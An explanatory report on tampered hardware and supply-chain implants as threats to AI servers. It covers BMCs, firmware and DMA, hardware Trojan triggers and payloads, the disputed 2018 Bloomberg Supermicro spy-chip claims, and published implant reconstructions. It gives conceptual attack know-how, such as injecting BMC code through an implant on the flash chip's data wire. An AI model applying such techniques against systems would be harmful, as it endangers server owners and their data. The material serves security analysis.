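# Tampered hardware and supply-chain implants as a threat to AI systems

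## What is tampered hardware, and where in an AI server could it sit?

Tampered hardware is computer equipment that someone has deliberately altered without its owner's knowledge. The alteration may be a rewritten program in a chip's memory, an extra part on a circuit board, or a change to the circuits inside a chip. An ordinary defect can do the same damage, but it isn't tampering because nobody planned it. When the alteration happens before the equipment reaches its owner, security specialists call it a supply-chain attack. The supply chain is all the firms that design, make, ship and service a product.

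Tampered hardware matters because software depends on the machine it runs on. An antivirus program can inspect only the data it gets from the processor and memory, and a tampered part can supply false data. Public interest in the subject dates largely from October 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek published a disputed report of spy chips on server boards from the American firm Supermicro.

Three AI terms recur throughout. Training is the process of repeatedly adjusting a model's internal numbers until the model does well on a large set of examples. For a large model, this takes weeks or months and can occupy tens of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI models. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer questions from people or programs, and it happens at every request for as long as the model is in service. Weights are the numbers that training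 produces, and they determine how the model behaves. Anyone who copies them has the core of the model without having paid for the training.

### The parts of an AI server

A server is a computer that sits in a rack and handles requests from other computers. Its chips sit on a motherboard, a large circuit board whose copper tracks carry power and signals between them. An AI server also has closely packed accelerators, usually graphics processing units (GPUs). The DGX B300, a server from the American chip designer NVIDIA, has eight GPUs and draws 14.5 kilowatts, about as much power as several electric ovens.

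The central processor (CPU) runs the operating system and hands work to the accelerators. The DGX B300 has two CPUs, which share 2 terabytes of memory. Each GPU also has 288 gigabytes of its own, about 2.3 terabytes in all. According to *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), a draft guideline from the US standards institute NIST, GPU memory holds the training data, the weights and the gradients (the corrections that each training step computes) during training. During inference, the accelerator often has to fetch the weights from this memory again for every fragment of text it produces. A thief or saboteur would therefore find the whole model in GPU memory, in working form. This memory shares a package with the accelerator, so the signals between them never cross the open board.

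The motherboard also has a small flash chip that permanently stores firmware, the low-level software that starts the machine. Start-up firmware on current servers follows a standard called UEFI. Malicious code in this chip runs before the operating system and, as Guo and Tomlinson note, survives both reinstalling the operating system and replacing the hard drive. Network cards, GPUs and storage controllers also have their own firmware.

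The baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer that lets administrators manage the server remotely. It can switch the server on and off, change its start-up settings and install firmware. A DGX B300 with fewer than three working power supplies won't start, but its BMC is still available. NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* describes how the company's security team used a BMC to write to the server's flash chip and turn off Secure Boot, which checks that start-up software has a valid signature. The BMC's firmware came from an outside supplier whose code runs in many manufacturers' servers. InfoQ's *BMC Vulnerabilities Put Thousands of Servers at Risk of Hardware-Level Compromise* (2026) reports that large GPU installations connect thousands of servers through shared management networks, so one compromised controller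 may open a route to others.

A data processing unit (DPU) is a network card with its own processors, which run networking, storage and security tasks for the server. The DGX B300 has two DPUs, for the storage and management networks, and eight other network cards that link its GPUs to other machines. In Rubin, a newer platform, NVIDIA keeps the DPU's tasks independent of the software on the CPU, which protects them from a compromised operating system. But the operating system also couldn't monitor what a tampered DPU did with the data passing through it.

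Plug-in cards and many other devices talk to the CPU over a connection called PCI Express (PCIe). Most of them use direct memory access (DMA), which lets a device read or write the server's memory without the processor copying each piece. This is much faster, but it gives a malicious device the same access. FitzPatrick's *The Tao of Hardware, The Te of Implants*, a paper for the Black Hat security conference, describes a device built around a $15 chip that identified itself to a network router as a disk controller. The router granted it memory access, and the device could then alter the core of the running operating system. Servers guard against this with an input-output memory management unit (IOMMU), which translates the addresses a device requests and applies access rules. However, Law points out that peripherals can exploit weaknesses in the IOMMU.

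In AI clusters, direct memory access extends beyond a single machine. With remote DMA, a network card in one server reads or writes memory in another, and large training runs rely on this to exchange gradients. In a Rubin rack, a fast link joins 72 GPUs into what NVIDIA describes as a single accelerator, and each CPU shares one range of memory addresses with its GPUs. Such racks are still built from trays of familiar parts. For the preceding generation, NVIDIA's *Appendix B* lists two CPUs, four GPUs, a DPU, a BMC and a security chip per tray. A tampered part may be able to reach well beyond its own tray, depending on what these links and their access rules allow.

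### Firmware, boards and chips

An attacker can alter a server's firmware without adding a component, by rewriting the software in the flash chip, the BMC, a network card or a drive. The attacker can do this with physical access to the device or over a network through a security flaw, so finding altered firmware does not prove that anyone touched the machine on its way to the buyer. An owner with a trustworthy copy of the correct firmware can compare it with the installed version and may be able to reinstall the correct one.

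A hardware implant is a component secretly added to a device, for example to a server's circuit board. FitzPatrick built several for a few dollars each. One combined a $2 controller board with a $1 radio and let an outsider switch an industrial controller's outputs without the controller's software detecting it. FitzPatrick concludes that anyone with basic electronics skills can make such implants. But FitzPatrick was free to open the routers and industrial controllers used in the demonstrations, so the prices cover only the parts, not the work of getting an implant into a data-centre server unnoticed.

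FitzPatrick argues that the most effective implants serve to install or assist malicious software, which is far more flexible than a fixed circuit. Margin Research's *The Secret Life of Supply Chains* (2022) takes the same view. An attack may therefore begin with a part on the board but operate mainly through altered firmware or a modified operating system.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious change to the circuitry inside a chip. It does not alter how the board looks, and the owner cannot remove it with an update. According to *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022), an attacker at a chip factory would probably add only a comparator or a few registers, since larger changes risk breaking the chip. An addition of that size would be a tiny fraction of a Rubin GPU's 336 billion transistors. But the attacker needs access to the chip's design or production, which very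 few people have.

Usage varies between authors. *An Automated Framework for Board-level Trojan Benchmarking* (2020) also applies the word "Trojan" to circuit boards, and notes that boards had received much less research attention than chips. Many writers also distinguish a backdoor, which the designer builds in on purpose, from a Trojan, which someone else secretly adds to the designer's product. The distinction is less clear when the person responsible is a rogue employee or a supplier who designed only one block of the chip. It is still useful in practice, because a buyer who compares a chip with its official design may find a Trojan that the factory added, but not a backdoor that is part of the design. A model backdoor, by contrast, is hidden behaviour in a trained AI model, and can exist on hardware that nobody has tampered with.

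### Trigger and payload

Most hardware Trojans have a trigger, which is the condition that activates the malicious circuit, and a payload, which is what the circuit then does. *AdaTest* (2022) illustrates this with two logic gates. The trigger is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when all its inputs are 1. Its output, *t*, goes to the payload, an XOR gate placed on one of the chip's ordinary signals, *s*. The XOR gate passes *s* through unchanged while *t* is 0 and flips each bit of *s* while *t* is 1.

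The attacker picks signals for the trigger that are almost never 1 at the same moment, so the chip passes its tests. Suppose a trigger responds to one particular 64-bit number, and a billion random 64-bit numbers pass through the circuit every second. There are 2⁶⁴ possible numbers, so the right one would turn up by accident about once in 585 years. An attacker who can send the number to the chip needs to do so only once. Until the trigger fires, according to *Hardware Trojan Detection through Information Flow Security Verification* (2018), the chip behaves like one without a Trojan.

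A trigger doesn't have to depend on an outside message. *Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* (2023) gives the example of a time bomb, which activates after a set period. Some Trojans have no trigger and are always on. *Automatic Hardware Trojan Insertion using Machine Learning* (2022) explains that, to stay hidden, these Trojans must leave the chip's normal outputs unchanged and work through side effects such as heat or current. The terms "trigger" and "payload" also apply to implants and altered firmware. For example, a BMC with malicious firmware might wait for a certain network message (the trigger) and then shut the server down (the payload).

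### From chip design to the repair bench

No single company makes an AI server. A chip designer describes the circuit in a specialised language and buys ready-made blocks for common functions. Margin Research compares these blocks to the libraries that programmers import, and estimates that one chip may contain the work of tens or hundreds of vendors. Design software from other firms turns the description into logic gates and then into a physical layout. Contractors may add circuits for testing, which can require access to the entire design. Researchers have shown that attackers can insert Trojans during this phase. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Controlled Circuit Aging* (2020) cites demonstrations at several steps of the design software, as well as a malicious processor that a research team made from the open-source Leon design.

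The layout then goes to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. An attacker there has a harder task, because the foundry receives only the chip's geometry and not the readable description. *An Extensible Framework for Quantifying the Coverage of Defenses Against Untrusted Foundries* (2019) says an attacker could add, substitute or remove circuitry. The hard part of adding circuitry is finding empty space and running a wire from there to a signal worth attacking. The defender also struggles, because the chip that comes back from the foundry is what *T-TER* (2019) calls a "literal black box". The foundry might also alter only some chips in a batch, so a clean sample proves little about the others.

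After a chip is packaged (enclosed and given external connections), other firms mount it on boards, assemble the server and load the firmware. Carriers and warehouses then handle the finished machine, which makes interdiction possible. In interdiction, someone intercepts a shipment, alters the goods and sends them on. Some servers are later resold through brokers. Servicing also gives people access to the hardware. NVIDIA's *DGX B200 Service Manual* has instructions for replacing power supplies, drives, network cards and the whole motherboard tray, and every spare part has its own supply chain.

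| Stage | Who has access | What they could change | What sort of check might notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | The designer's engineers | The chip's logic, before any copy exists | Review by a second team; simulation |
| Licensed blocks | Outside firms that sell ready-made circuits | The block, and with it every chip that includes it | Mathematical analysis of what the block can do |
| Design software and test circuits | Toolmakers and contractors | The design on its way from description to layout | Comparison of each step's output with its input |
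| Chip factory | Foundry staff | The physical layout, in all chips or only some | Electrical tests; images of the finished chip |
| Packaging | Packaging and testing firms | Parts and connections inside the package | X-ray images; electrical tests |
| Board production | Board designers, makers and assemblers | Copper tracks and components, including extra ones | Comparison with the drawings and parts list |
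| Server assembly | The server maker and its firmware suppliers | Firmware in the flash chip, BMC and cards | Signature checks; comparison with a trusted copy |
| Shipping and storage | Carriers, warehouses, anyone who intercepts the goods | Boards, cards and firmware for a chosen buyer | Seals, photographs, firmware checks on arrival |
| Resale | Brokers and earlier owners | The same, and substitution of counterfeit parts | Serial numbers and the maker's records |
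| Repair | Technicians and spare-part suppliers | Any replaceable part, and its firmware | Service logs; a new firmware check afterwards |

*Information Flow Tracking Methods for Protecting Cyber-Physical Systems against Hardware Trojans* argues that the earlier an attacker acts, the wider the effect and the lower the cost, since one infected block can be used in many different chips. But an attacker who corrupts a licensed block has little control over where it ends up, and each additional copy is another chance of discovery. Interdiction affects only a few machines, but the attacker knows who they belong to.

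How often hardware is tampered with is a separate question. Guo and Tomlinson describe the supply chain for AI hardware as "high-volume, concentrated, and poorly secured", and warn that states and other attackers target servers, accelerators and network equipment. They name actual incidents in the software supply chain, including a malicious component in the AI programming framework PyTorch in December 2022, but none in the hardware supply chain.

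### Theft, false results and loss of service

The most obvious use of tampered hardware is to steal secrets. On an AI server, these include the weights, the training data and whatever users type in. A payload must both read the secrets and get them out, whether over the network, by radio or through a person who later collects the device. A large model's weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, and a transfer of that size may attract notice. If the server stores an encrypted copy of the model, a payload could achieve as much with far less traffic by leaking the encryption key, which can be as short as 32 bytes. The attacker would still need to obtain the encrypted copy by other means.

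Falsified results are harder to recognise because the machine keeps running and returns wrong answers, perhaps only when a trigger occurs. Untampered hardware can also return wrong answers through what Guo and Tomlinson describe as silent data corruption, in which a defective chip that passed factory testing makes arithmetic errors without any warning. An operator who finds an error in an accelerator's calculations can therefore attribute it to a defect, and will usually be right. Repeating the work on a second machine can expose errors from either cause, unless both machines carry the same Trojan.

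Loss of service ranges from a slowdown to permanent destruction of the machine. Causing it takes little sophistication, since a BMC can cut the power as part of its normal functions. Large AI clusters are sensitive to such failures. According to Guo and Tomlinson, hardware breaks down daily and sometimes hourly, and the loss of one server can halt a training run that has lasted for weeks. Operators therefore save their progress regularly so they can restart from the last saved point. This works for scattered breakdowns but would help much less if the same trigger disabled thousands of servers at once and no clean replacements were available.

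## What did Bloomberg report in 2018, and does the evidence support it?

On 4 October 2018 Bloomberg Businessweek published "The Big Hack", in which Jordan Robertson and Michael Riley reported that China's military had secretly put spy chips on motherboards made for Supermicro, a server maker in San Jose, California. They wrote that the boards had reached almost 30 companies, including Amazon and Apple. Such a chip would be a hardware implant, not a hardware Trojan. Supermicro, Amazon and Apple denied the story. No government has confirmed it, and as of October 2026 nobody had publicly shown one of the chips. Bloomberg has stood by its reporting, and in February 2021 it published a longer investigation with named witnesses.

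### A chip disguised as an ordinary part

Bloomberg described the alleged chip as "not much bigger than a grain of rice" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2018). Its makers reportedly disguised it as a signal conditioning coupler, a small, common part that an inspector would have little reason to examine (Meyer, 2018, *China's Military Reportedly Snuck Spy Chips Onto Hardware Used by U.S. Warships*). US officials told Bloomberg that the chip let spies modify the server's operating system, contact the machine from outside and take control of it.

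The chip's location on the board is less clear. *Making sense of the Supermicro motherboard attack*, a post on the University of Cambridge security researchers' blog Light Blue Touchpaper, analyzes the animation in Bloomberg's article and identifies the board as a Supermicro B1DRi. In the animation, the chip sits on an unused mounting position between the baseboard management controller (BMC) and the flash chip that probably holds the BMC's firmware. The post warns that the animation might be only an artist's concept, so a reader can't tell whether Bloomberg's sources described this position or an illustrator chose it.

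In Bloomberg's account, the discovery began with Elemental, an American firm that sold servers for compressing video. Amazon was preparing to buy Elemental in 2015 and hired an outside company to check its security. According to Hackaday's *Malicious Component Found on Server Motherboards Supplied to Numerous Companies* (2018), a contractor in Canada then found the chip on Elemental's motherboards. Supermicro had supplied those boards from factories in China. Meyer adds that the find reportedly set off a secret US investigation, still open three years later, and that Amazon supposedly found more altered boards in its Chinese data centres. Apple insiders told Bloomberg that Apple had also found malicious chips on Supermicro boards in 2015.

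Bloomberg blamed a unit of China's People's Liberation Army. It reported that US investigators had traced the chips to four factories run by Supermicro's Chinese subcontractors, and that middlemen had bribed or threatened managers there into changing the boards' design. Because factories make boards in batches, the attacker would have had to either alter many boards, at a greater risk of discovery, or know in advance which boards were going to which buyer.

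Elemental's customers made the story more alarming because they included US Defense Department data centres and the CIA's drone operations. But *SinoTech* (Brown and Zhao, 2018), a summary for the legal site Lawfare, points out that Bloomberg did not claim anyone had compromised the servers there. Some of the news coverage did not make this distinction.

The article relied on 17 unnamed sources. Meyer counts six current and former national security officials, two people inside Amazon's cloud division and three inside Apple, which leaves six others. *Apple Calls on Bloomberg to Retract Story That Claimed China Snuck Spy* (Fleishman, 2018) reproduces a statement in which Bloomberg said that the 17 had "confirmed the manipulation of hardware and other elements of the attacks". The statement doesn't show how many of them had held an altered board, how many had read a report about one, and how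 many had only heard that an investigation existed.

Joe FitzPatrick, an expert named in the article and the builder of the cheap implants described earlier, soon expressed doubts. He had explained to the reporters how such devices work in general. According to Fleishman, he said in a podcast that the published scenario "didn't make sense" to him. It also matched his hypothetical examples so closely that the details seemed to him to come from those conversations. If he is right, the reporters or their sources may have turned a description of what an attacker could do into a claim about what one had done. The resemblance doesn't prove this, because a spy who wanted a working implant might well choose the design an expert would suggest.

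### A second implant, in a network socket

On 9 October 2018 Bloomberg published another article, about a different device. Its named source was Yossi Appleboum, co-head of the security firm Sepio Systems. Engadget's *China accused of planting spy chips in US telecom's network* (2018) reports that a large US telecom company had noticed unusual communications from a Supermicro server. Appleboum inspected the server and found an implant built into its Ethernet connector, the socket for the network cable. He concluded that someone had modified the server at a factory in Guangzhou, in southern China.

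Bloomberg said that Appleboum had supplied documents and other evidence, but it didn't publish them. Appleboum was bound by a confidentiality agreement and did not name the telecom company. The technology site Motherboard therefore asked ten US telecom companies whether they were the one, and HSToday carried the results. Among the four largest carriers, T-Mobile denied being the company, Sprint said it used no Supermicro equipment, AT&T said the devices were not part of its network, and Verizon said its network was unaffected. Their answers leave fewer likely candidates, but a smaller company could also fit Bloomberg's description.

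The second article offers little support for the first. The implant was in a different part of the server, the discovery didn't involve Amazon or Apple, and Appleboum didn't claim that the two cases were connected. He also told Bloomberg that he had seen similar changes made by contractors in China to other vendors' equipment (SiliconANGLE, 2018). If so, the weakness lay in contract manufacturing generally, and Supermicro was one of many customers. Bruce Schneier, a widely followed security specialist, was undecided at this point. He called the new story plausible and the denials predictable, but he wanted to see a photograph (Schneier, 2018, *Another Bloomberg Story about Supply-Chain Hardware Attacks from China*).

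### What the companies denied

The denials were unusually specific. Apple (2018) said it had "never found malicious chips, 'hardware manipulations' or vulnerabilities purposely planted in any server". It said it had never contacted the FBI about such an incident and knew of no FBI investigation. It also disputed details that an outsider with access to its records could check. Bloomberg had linked about 7,000 Supermicro servers to Topsy, a search company Apple had bought. Apple put the number at about 2,000 and said it had never run its voice assistant Siri on servers sold to it by Supermicro.

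Apple suggested that Bloomberg had confused the story with a 2016 incident in which Apple found an infected driver on one Supermicro server in a laboratory. A driver is a program that lets the operating system work with a particular device, so this infection was in software and involved no added hardware. Apple judged it accidental. A source who had heard about the incident second-hand could have misremembered it. But one infected driver doesn't easily explain Bloomberg's account, which dated the chip to 2015 and said that three Apple insiders had described it.

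Bloomberg claimed that Apple had found chips and told few of its own staff. Apple denied finding any, which contradicts that claim but doesn't rule out an undetected implant. It said it had searched across many teams and that nobody had heard of the investigation. A senior security engineer told BuzzFeed News, in remarks that Gizmodo repeated, that the internal inquiry was "endoscopic" and that Apple had received no chip, board or email to work from. Tim Cook, Apple's chief executive, then asked for a retraction, which Apple had never publicly done before. Supermicro's chief executive also called for one a few days later (MacRumors, *Supermicro CEO Joins Cook in Calling for Bloomberg to Retract Supply Chain*, 2018).

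In *Setting the Record Straight on Bloomberg BusinessWeek’s Erroneous Article*, Steve Schmidt, the security chief of Amazon Web Services, denied that Amazon had ever found modified hardware in any of its data centres or taken part in a government investigation. He wrote that Amazon had commissioned only one outside security report on Elemental, and that the report recommended some fixes but identified no problem with chips or hardware. He also said that Bloomberg admitted it had never seen the report. Bloomberg had presented the sale of Amazon's Beijing equipment to a partner, Sinnet, as a way to get rid of tainted servers. Schmidt said that new Chinese rules had required the transfer.

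Bloomberg and Amazon contradict each other on whether the outside company reported a strange chip in 2015, which a third party could check. Amazon could have strengthened its case by publishing the report, though such documents usually list weaknesses that a company wants to keep private. Bloomberg could have strengthened its case by naming the testers or publishing their findings.

In a letter to customers on 18 October, Supermicro (2018) said that nobody had shown it a board with an unauthorised chip, and reminded them how difficult it is to prove that something did not happen. It then hired an outside firm to investigate. On 11 December, Supermicro (2018) announced that the firm had found "absolutely no evidence of malicious hardware on our motherboards". Citing a person familiar with the work, Menn (2018) named the firm as Nardello & Co. in the Reuters report *Super Micro says review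 found no malicious chips in motherboards*.

The investigators tested what Supermicro called a representative sample. It included the type of board in Bloomberg's illustration, boards bought by companies named in the article, and newer boards. According to Menn's source, Nardello also examined software and design files and looked for signals leaving the boards. It found nothing suspicious. Supermicro did not say that the sample included any of the machines in which Amazon, Apple or the government had supposedly found chips. It published a letter about the findings but not the full report, and did not give the sample size.

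The missing sample size matters because an attacker may alter only a few boards. If one board in a thousand carried an implant, a random sample of 100 boards would contain no altered board about 90 per cent of the time (0.999^100). Investigators would need to sample about 3,000 boards to cut that chance to 5 per cent. The audit is therefore fair evidence against a chip on every board of a given model, but weak evidence against a chip on a few boards meant for chosen customers. Supermicro also commissioned the audit, which gives sceptics another reason to want the full report.

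In its letter, Supermicro also described its normal safeguards. Its staff work at the contractors' factories, machines there inspect and test the boards repeatedly, and no single employee or contractor can see the whole design. These tests should catch any board that differs from its design, including one with an added chip, unless the attacker also changed the design files that the factory uses for comparison.

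### What governments said

Two days after the first article, the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) said that it had "no reason to doubt" the companies' statements at the time, according to Reuters' *DHS says no reason to doubt firms’ China hack denials* (2018). It took the same position as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which had backed the statements from Apple and Amazon. Both agencies were giving opinions about the companies' credibility, formed within days, and neither said that it had examined any boards.

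Later statements from officials cast more doubt on the story. Kirstjen Nielsen, who headed DHS, said her department had no evidence supporting the article, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Cyber Week in Review* (2018). In CyberScoop's *NSA official*, Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said that people across government and industry had looked hard for evidence of the attack and found none. "I worry that we're chasing shadows right now," he told an audience in Washington. His account is stronger than the first DHS statement because he was describing the result of an effort to confirm the story.

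Dan Coats, who oversaw all the US intelligence agencies as Director of National Intelligence, was more guarded. "We've seen no evidence of that, but we're not taking anything for granted," he said in CyberScoop's *Coats* (2018). Christopher Wray, the FBI's director, told senators to "be careful what you read", but he would not confirm or deny whether there was an investigation. Supermicro later thanked him for questioning the truth of the reports, but in Brown and Zhao's account, he never said that the article was false. If Bloomberg was right that there was a criminal or counterintelligence inquiry, the FBI would have known more about it than any other agency.

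By the end of November, Schneier did not think the story was real (Schneier, 2018, *That Bloomberg Supply-Chain-Hack Story*). He reasoned that if someone had put malicious chips on large numbers of motherboards, a photograph would have appeared by then. He added that attackers have easier and less obvious ways to add a backdoor to network equipment. The first reason would be weaker if the attackers had altered only a handful of machines. The second applies at any scale, because altered firmware can give an attacker similar control without adding a part to the board. It doesn't rule out a chip, though, since a spy agency may use a harder method when it wants access that survives a firmware update.

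### "The Long Hack"

Robertson and Riley returned to the subject on 12 February 2021 with "The Long Hack", which traced suspicions about Supermicro over a decade. It described several separate events, only some of which involved an added chip.

In the oldest case, according to the article, the Defense Department found in 2010 that thousands of its servers were sending data about military networks to China. Data Center Dynamics' *Years later, Bloomberg doubles down on disputed Supermicro supply chain hack story* attributes this to "secret chips" on the motherboards. PC Perspective's *Announcing The Supermicro Spy Chip Sequel* (2021) gives a more exact description, in which someone had hidden code in spare memory on the BIOS chip, the ordinary flash chip that holds the start-up firmware. The code loaded itself into main memory and contacted a machine elsewhere. That is a firmware attack on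 a chip that belonged on the board. The attacker might have installed the code in a factory, or after delivery by exploiting a suitable security flaw.

The second event took place in 2014 at Intel, the American processor maker. Bloomberg reported that Chinese hackers got into Intel's network after a server downloaded malicious software from Supermicro's update site. This was a software supply-chain attack and involved no altered hardware. Intel acknowledged a problem with another company's software on two of its systems, but said the problem did not affect its network or data.

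The FBI claims most resemble the 2018 story. Bloomberg wrote that the bureau had been investigating since about 2012, and that in 2015 it warned several companies that Chinese operatives had hidden an extra chip, loaded with backdoor code, in one manufacturer's servers. Some people who had heard such warnings now agreed to be named. Mike Quinn, a former senior executive at Cisco and Microsoft, said that US Air Force officials had told him about added chips on Supermicro motherboards. Mike Janke, a co-founder of the investment firm DataTribe, said that the FBI had briefed two security companies he advised, and that those companies had examined actual tampered boards and confirmed that the chips existed.

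Quinn's account persuaded Schneier. In *Chinese Supply-Chain Attack on Computer Systems* (2021), he quoted his own doubts from 2018 and wrote, "I seem to have been wrong." His change of mind is partly reasonable, because a named executive risks his reputation if he invents a briefing, and several people independently described similar warnings. But neither Quinn nor Janke claimed to have examined a board. Quinn reported what officials had told him, and Janke reported what two unnamed companies had told him about their work. Their testimony is good evidence that some US officials believed the chips existed and warned others about them, but weaker evidence that the officials were right, because several people can receive the same warning from one mistaken source.

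Hackett (2021) remained unconvinced by Bloomberg's second investigation in *Bloomberg's 'big hack' sequel only raises more questions*. AppleInsider's *SuperMicro server spy chip story returns, with no more proof than before* (2021) argued that nothing in the investigation corroborated the original claims about Apple. This objection is fair for Apple and Amazon, because the investigation did nothing to refute their denials. It is less fair to Quinn and Janke, who spoke about added chips on Supermicro boards generally.

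Supermicro (2021) called the article a "mishmash" of old and inaccurate allegations. It also quoted the NSA, which stood by its 2018 comments and told Bloomberg that it "cannot confirm" that the newly described incident or the response to it occurred. An agency might say this because nothing happened, because it has no records, or because it isn't allowed to discuss them.

Some later accounts combine these claims into a single attack. CCDCOE's *SuperMicro supply chain breach (since 2010)*, an entry in a cyber law reference work from a NATO-accredited research centre, lists the Pentagon, Intel, Apple and Amazon as targets of one operation. It gives the rice-sized chip as the method and, citing Intel, names the Chinese hacking group APT 17 as the suspect. But Intel's attackers used a software update, so linking them to the Pentagon's firmware or Amazon's alleged chip requires separate evidence.

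| Alleged event | What the attacker changed | Kind of attack | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon, 2010 | Code in the start-up flash chip | Firmware | NSA "cannot confirm" it |
| Intel, 2014 | An update from Supermicro's site | Software | Intel acknowledged a problem but reported no harm |
| Elemental and Amazon, 2015 | A chip added to the motherboard | Hardware implant | Amazon denies it |
| Apple, 2015 | A chip added to the motherboard | Hardware implant | Apple denies it |
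| FBI warnings, 2015 | A chip added to one maker's servers | Hardware implant | The FBI has not publicly confirmed them |
| Apple laboratory, 2016 | A driver on one server | Software | Apple confirms it and calls it accidental |
| US telecom company, 2018 | An implant in the network socket | Hardware implant | The four largest carriers deny it |

People involved have acknowledged only two of the events, one at Intel and one in Apple's laboratory, and both concerned software. The only public evidence for any of the added chips in the table is the accounts of witnesses, most of them anonymous.

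### What would settle the matter

The best evidence would be an altered board that independent laboratories could examine. They would compare it with Supermicro's drawings and a clean board of the same model, X-ray it, and remove the suspect part to see what it contained. They would also need to know who had held the board since it left the factory, because someone could have soldered on a chip later. A photograph could help other owners look for the same part on their boards, but on its own it would be weaker evidence because it might show a harmless coupler or a fake. Documents such as the 2015 report on Elemental or the FBI's records of its briefings could also help.

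As of October 2026, Bloomberg had published no photograph of a real chip, and no laboratory had publicly described an altered Supermicro board from any of the cases it reported. A March 2026 US indictment of people tied to Supermicro concerns smuggling, though some websites treat it as proof of tampering.

Secrecy could explain part of this gap. If the FBI seized the boards for a counterintelligence case, it could keep them classified for decades, and the companies that examined them would have to stay silent. Wray's refusal to discuss an investigation and the NSA's choice of words in 2021 are consistent with that possibility, but also with there having been nothing to find. An official who isn't allowed to discuss investigations would give the same answer in either case, so such silence is only weak evidence for either.

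The companies' denials are harder to explain this way. A firm under a secrecy order can decline to comment, but Apple and Amazon volunteered long, detailed denials, and Apple said it was under no gag order. Both companies are publicly traded and risk lawsuits if they mislead investors. Techdirt's *Detailed And Thorough Debunking Of Bloomberg's Sketchy Story About Supply Chain Hack* rejects the suggestion that the two companies and the US and British governments were all lying. It is still possible that a few employees with security clearances knew about the chips and the people who wrote the denials did not. But those employees would have had to keep the secret at both companies, despite internal searches aimed at exactly this question.

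Secrecy is also a less convincing explanation for the lack of physical evidence if the alleged operation was large. The US government could plausibly collect every altered board from two or three cooperative customers, but Bloomberg described almost 30 companies. Supermicro's servers stood in data centres around the world, where owners, repair technicians and second-hand buyers could open them. After Bloomberg's report in October 2018, they all had a reason to look, and a security researcher who found such a chip would have become famous. They could have missed an operation limited to a few machines, but that would be much smaller than the one Bloomberg reported.

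## Could a chip the size of a grain of rice take over a server?

After Bloomberg's 2018 article, several engineers worked out how such a chip could function, and a few built partial versions. They showed that a very small part can make a server's baseboard management controller (BMC) run an attacker's code, which can lead to control of the whole server. But none publicly demonstrated a reliable implant at the size Bloomberg described.

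### How a small part can control a large computer

In a post on his site Securing Hardware, FitzPatrick called it far-fetched that a chip the size of a pencil point could run a full set of spying tools, but he thought it could subvert the rest of the machine. The BMC already has a processor, memory and a network connection, so the chip only has to change some of the instructions that the BMC runs.

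Each time a BMC starts, it reads its firmware from a flash chip. On the board in Bloomberg's animation, the data probably travels over a Serial Peripheral Interface (SPI), a simple connection with four signal wires. *Much Ado About Hardware Implants* (Wood, 2018), written for the security firm NCC Group, explains that an implant on those wires can let most of the data pass and replace selected pieces. The flash chip still holds the correct firmware, so an inspector who removes the chip and compares its contents with a clean copy will find no difference.

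Wood described the BMC as "the most privileged security domain in the system". It runs whenever the server has mains power, even when the main processors are off. Its normal functions let an intruder watch the screen, type commands and start the server from a disk image. Many BMCs also act as a basic graphics card, which connects them to PCIe and may let them read and write the server's main memory. A 2019 demonstration used this access on an HPE server. *Lights Out* (Moore, 2026) reports that researchers recovered the encryption keys of the destructive malware NotPetya from a locked machine. An IOMMU can block such access if the owner has configured it properly.

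### The reconstructions

Theo Markettos, the Cambridge researcher who wrote the Light Blue Touchpaper post, worked from Bloomberg's pictures, which showed a six-pin part in a ceramic package of about 1 by 2 millimetres. Six pins would be enough for the four SPI wires and two power connections. Markettos thought a chip this small could make only limited changes to the data, but that these might be enough. The BMC's start-up program included an option to load the operating system over the network. If that option was enabled on the board, which he did not establish, the implant would only have to redirect the BMC to a server the attacker controlled.

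The pictures are a weak basis for such detail. Another hardware specialist, Hector Martin, matched the pictured part to a radio component used in mobile phones. FitzPatrick was certain the images were mock-ups and noted that this component would look suspicious on a server board.

Trammell Hudson, who had previously demonstrated firmware attacks on Apple laptops, built a working prototype of an implant for a Supermicro BMC and presented it in a 2018 conference talk, *Modchips of the State*. The implant replaced a single resistor on the wire that carries data from the flash chip to the BMC. Because a resistor has only two contacts, the implant had no power supply, no timing signal, and no direct information about which part of the flash chip the BMC was requesting. Hudson designed it to draw power from the data signal and to derive the timing and position from the data.

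By interrupting the wire, the implant could turn a 1 into a 0, but not a 0 into a 1. Hudson got around this limit by targeting blank flash memory, which contains only 1s. To insert the letter H, for example, an implant would change 11111111 to 01001000. The area where the BMC stores its settings had plenty of blank space, so Hudson's implant inserted a short script there, and the BMC ran it during start-up.

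The script only printed a message, which proved that the BMC was running Hudson's code, but he did not take over the main processors or send out any data. His prototype was slightly larger than the resistor and relied on a programmable chip that hung off the side of the board. The live demonstration used a software imitation of the BMC, on which the implant worked about half the time. Hudson told the audience that it worked about one time in eight on a real board, but he later corrected this to about one in 80. At that rate, a BMC that restarted once a month would run the script about once every seven years.

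Hudson considered reliability and size ordinary engineering problems. In remarks quoted in TechSpot's *Hobbyists can plant hidden spy chips on motherboards for $200*, he said an attacker with some money would not have found the job hard. He is probably right about size, since Wood noted that manufacturers already sold capable microcontrollers in 1.5-millimetre packages. Reliability is less certain, because nobody has publicly shown a chip that small working dependably on power drawn from a data wire.

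In 2019 Monta Elkins, a researcher at the security firm Foxguard, altered a Cisco ASA 5505 firewall, a device that filters network traffic. He programmed a chip on a $2 hobbyist board, then removed the chip and soldered it to the firewall's circuit board. *Adding a Hardware Backdoor to a Networked Computer* (Schneier, 2019) quotes a Wired report that Elkins used a $150 soldering station and a $40 microscope. According to Sophos News' *Soldering spy chips inside firewalls is now a cheap hack, shows researcher* (2019), the chip sat next to the serial port, a socket that lets an administrator give the firewall commands directly. Wired reported that the change would give a remote attacker deep control and that most administrators probably wouldn't notice it.

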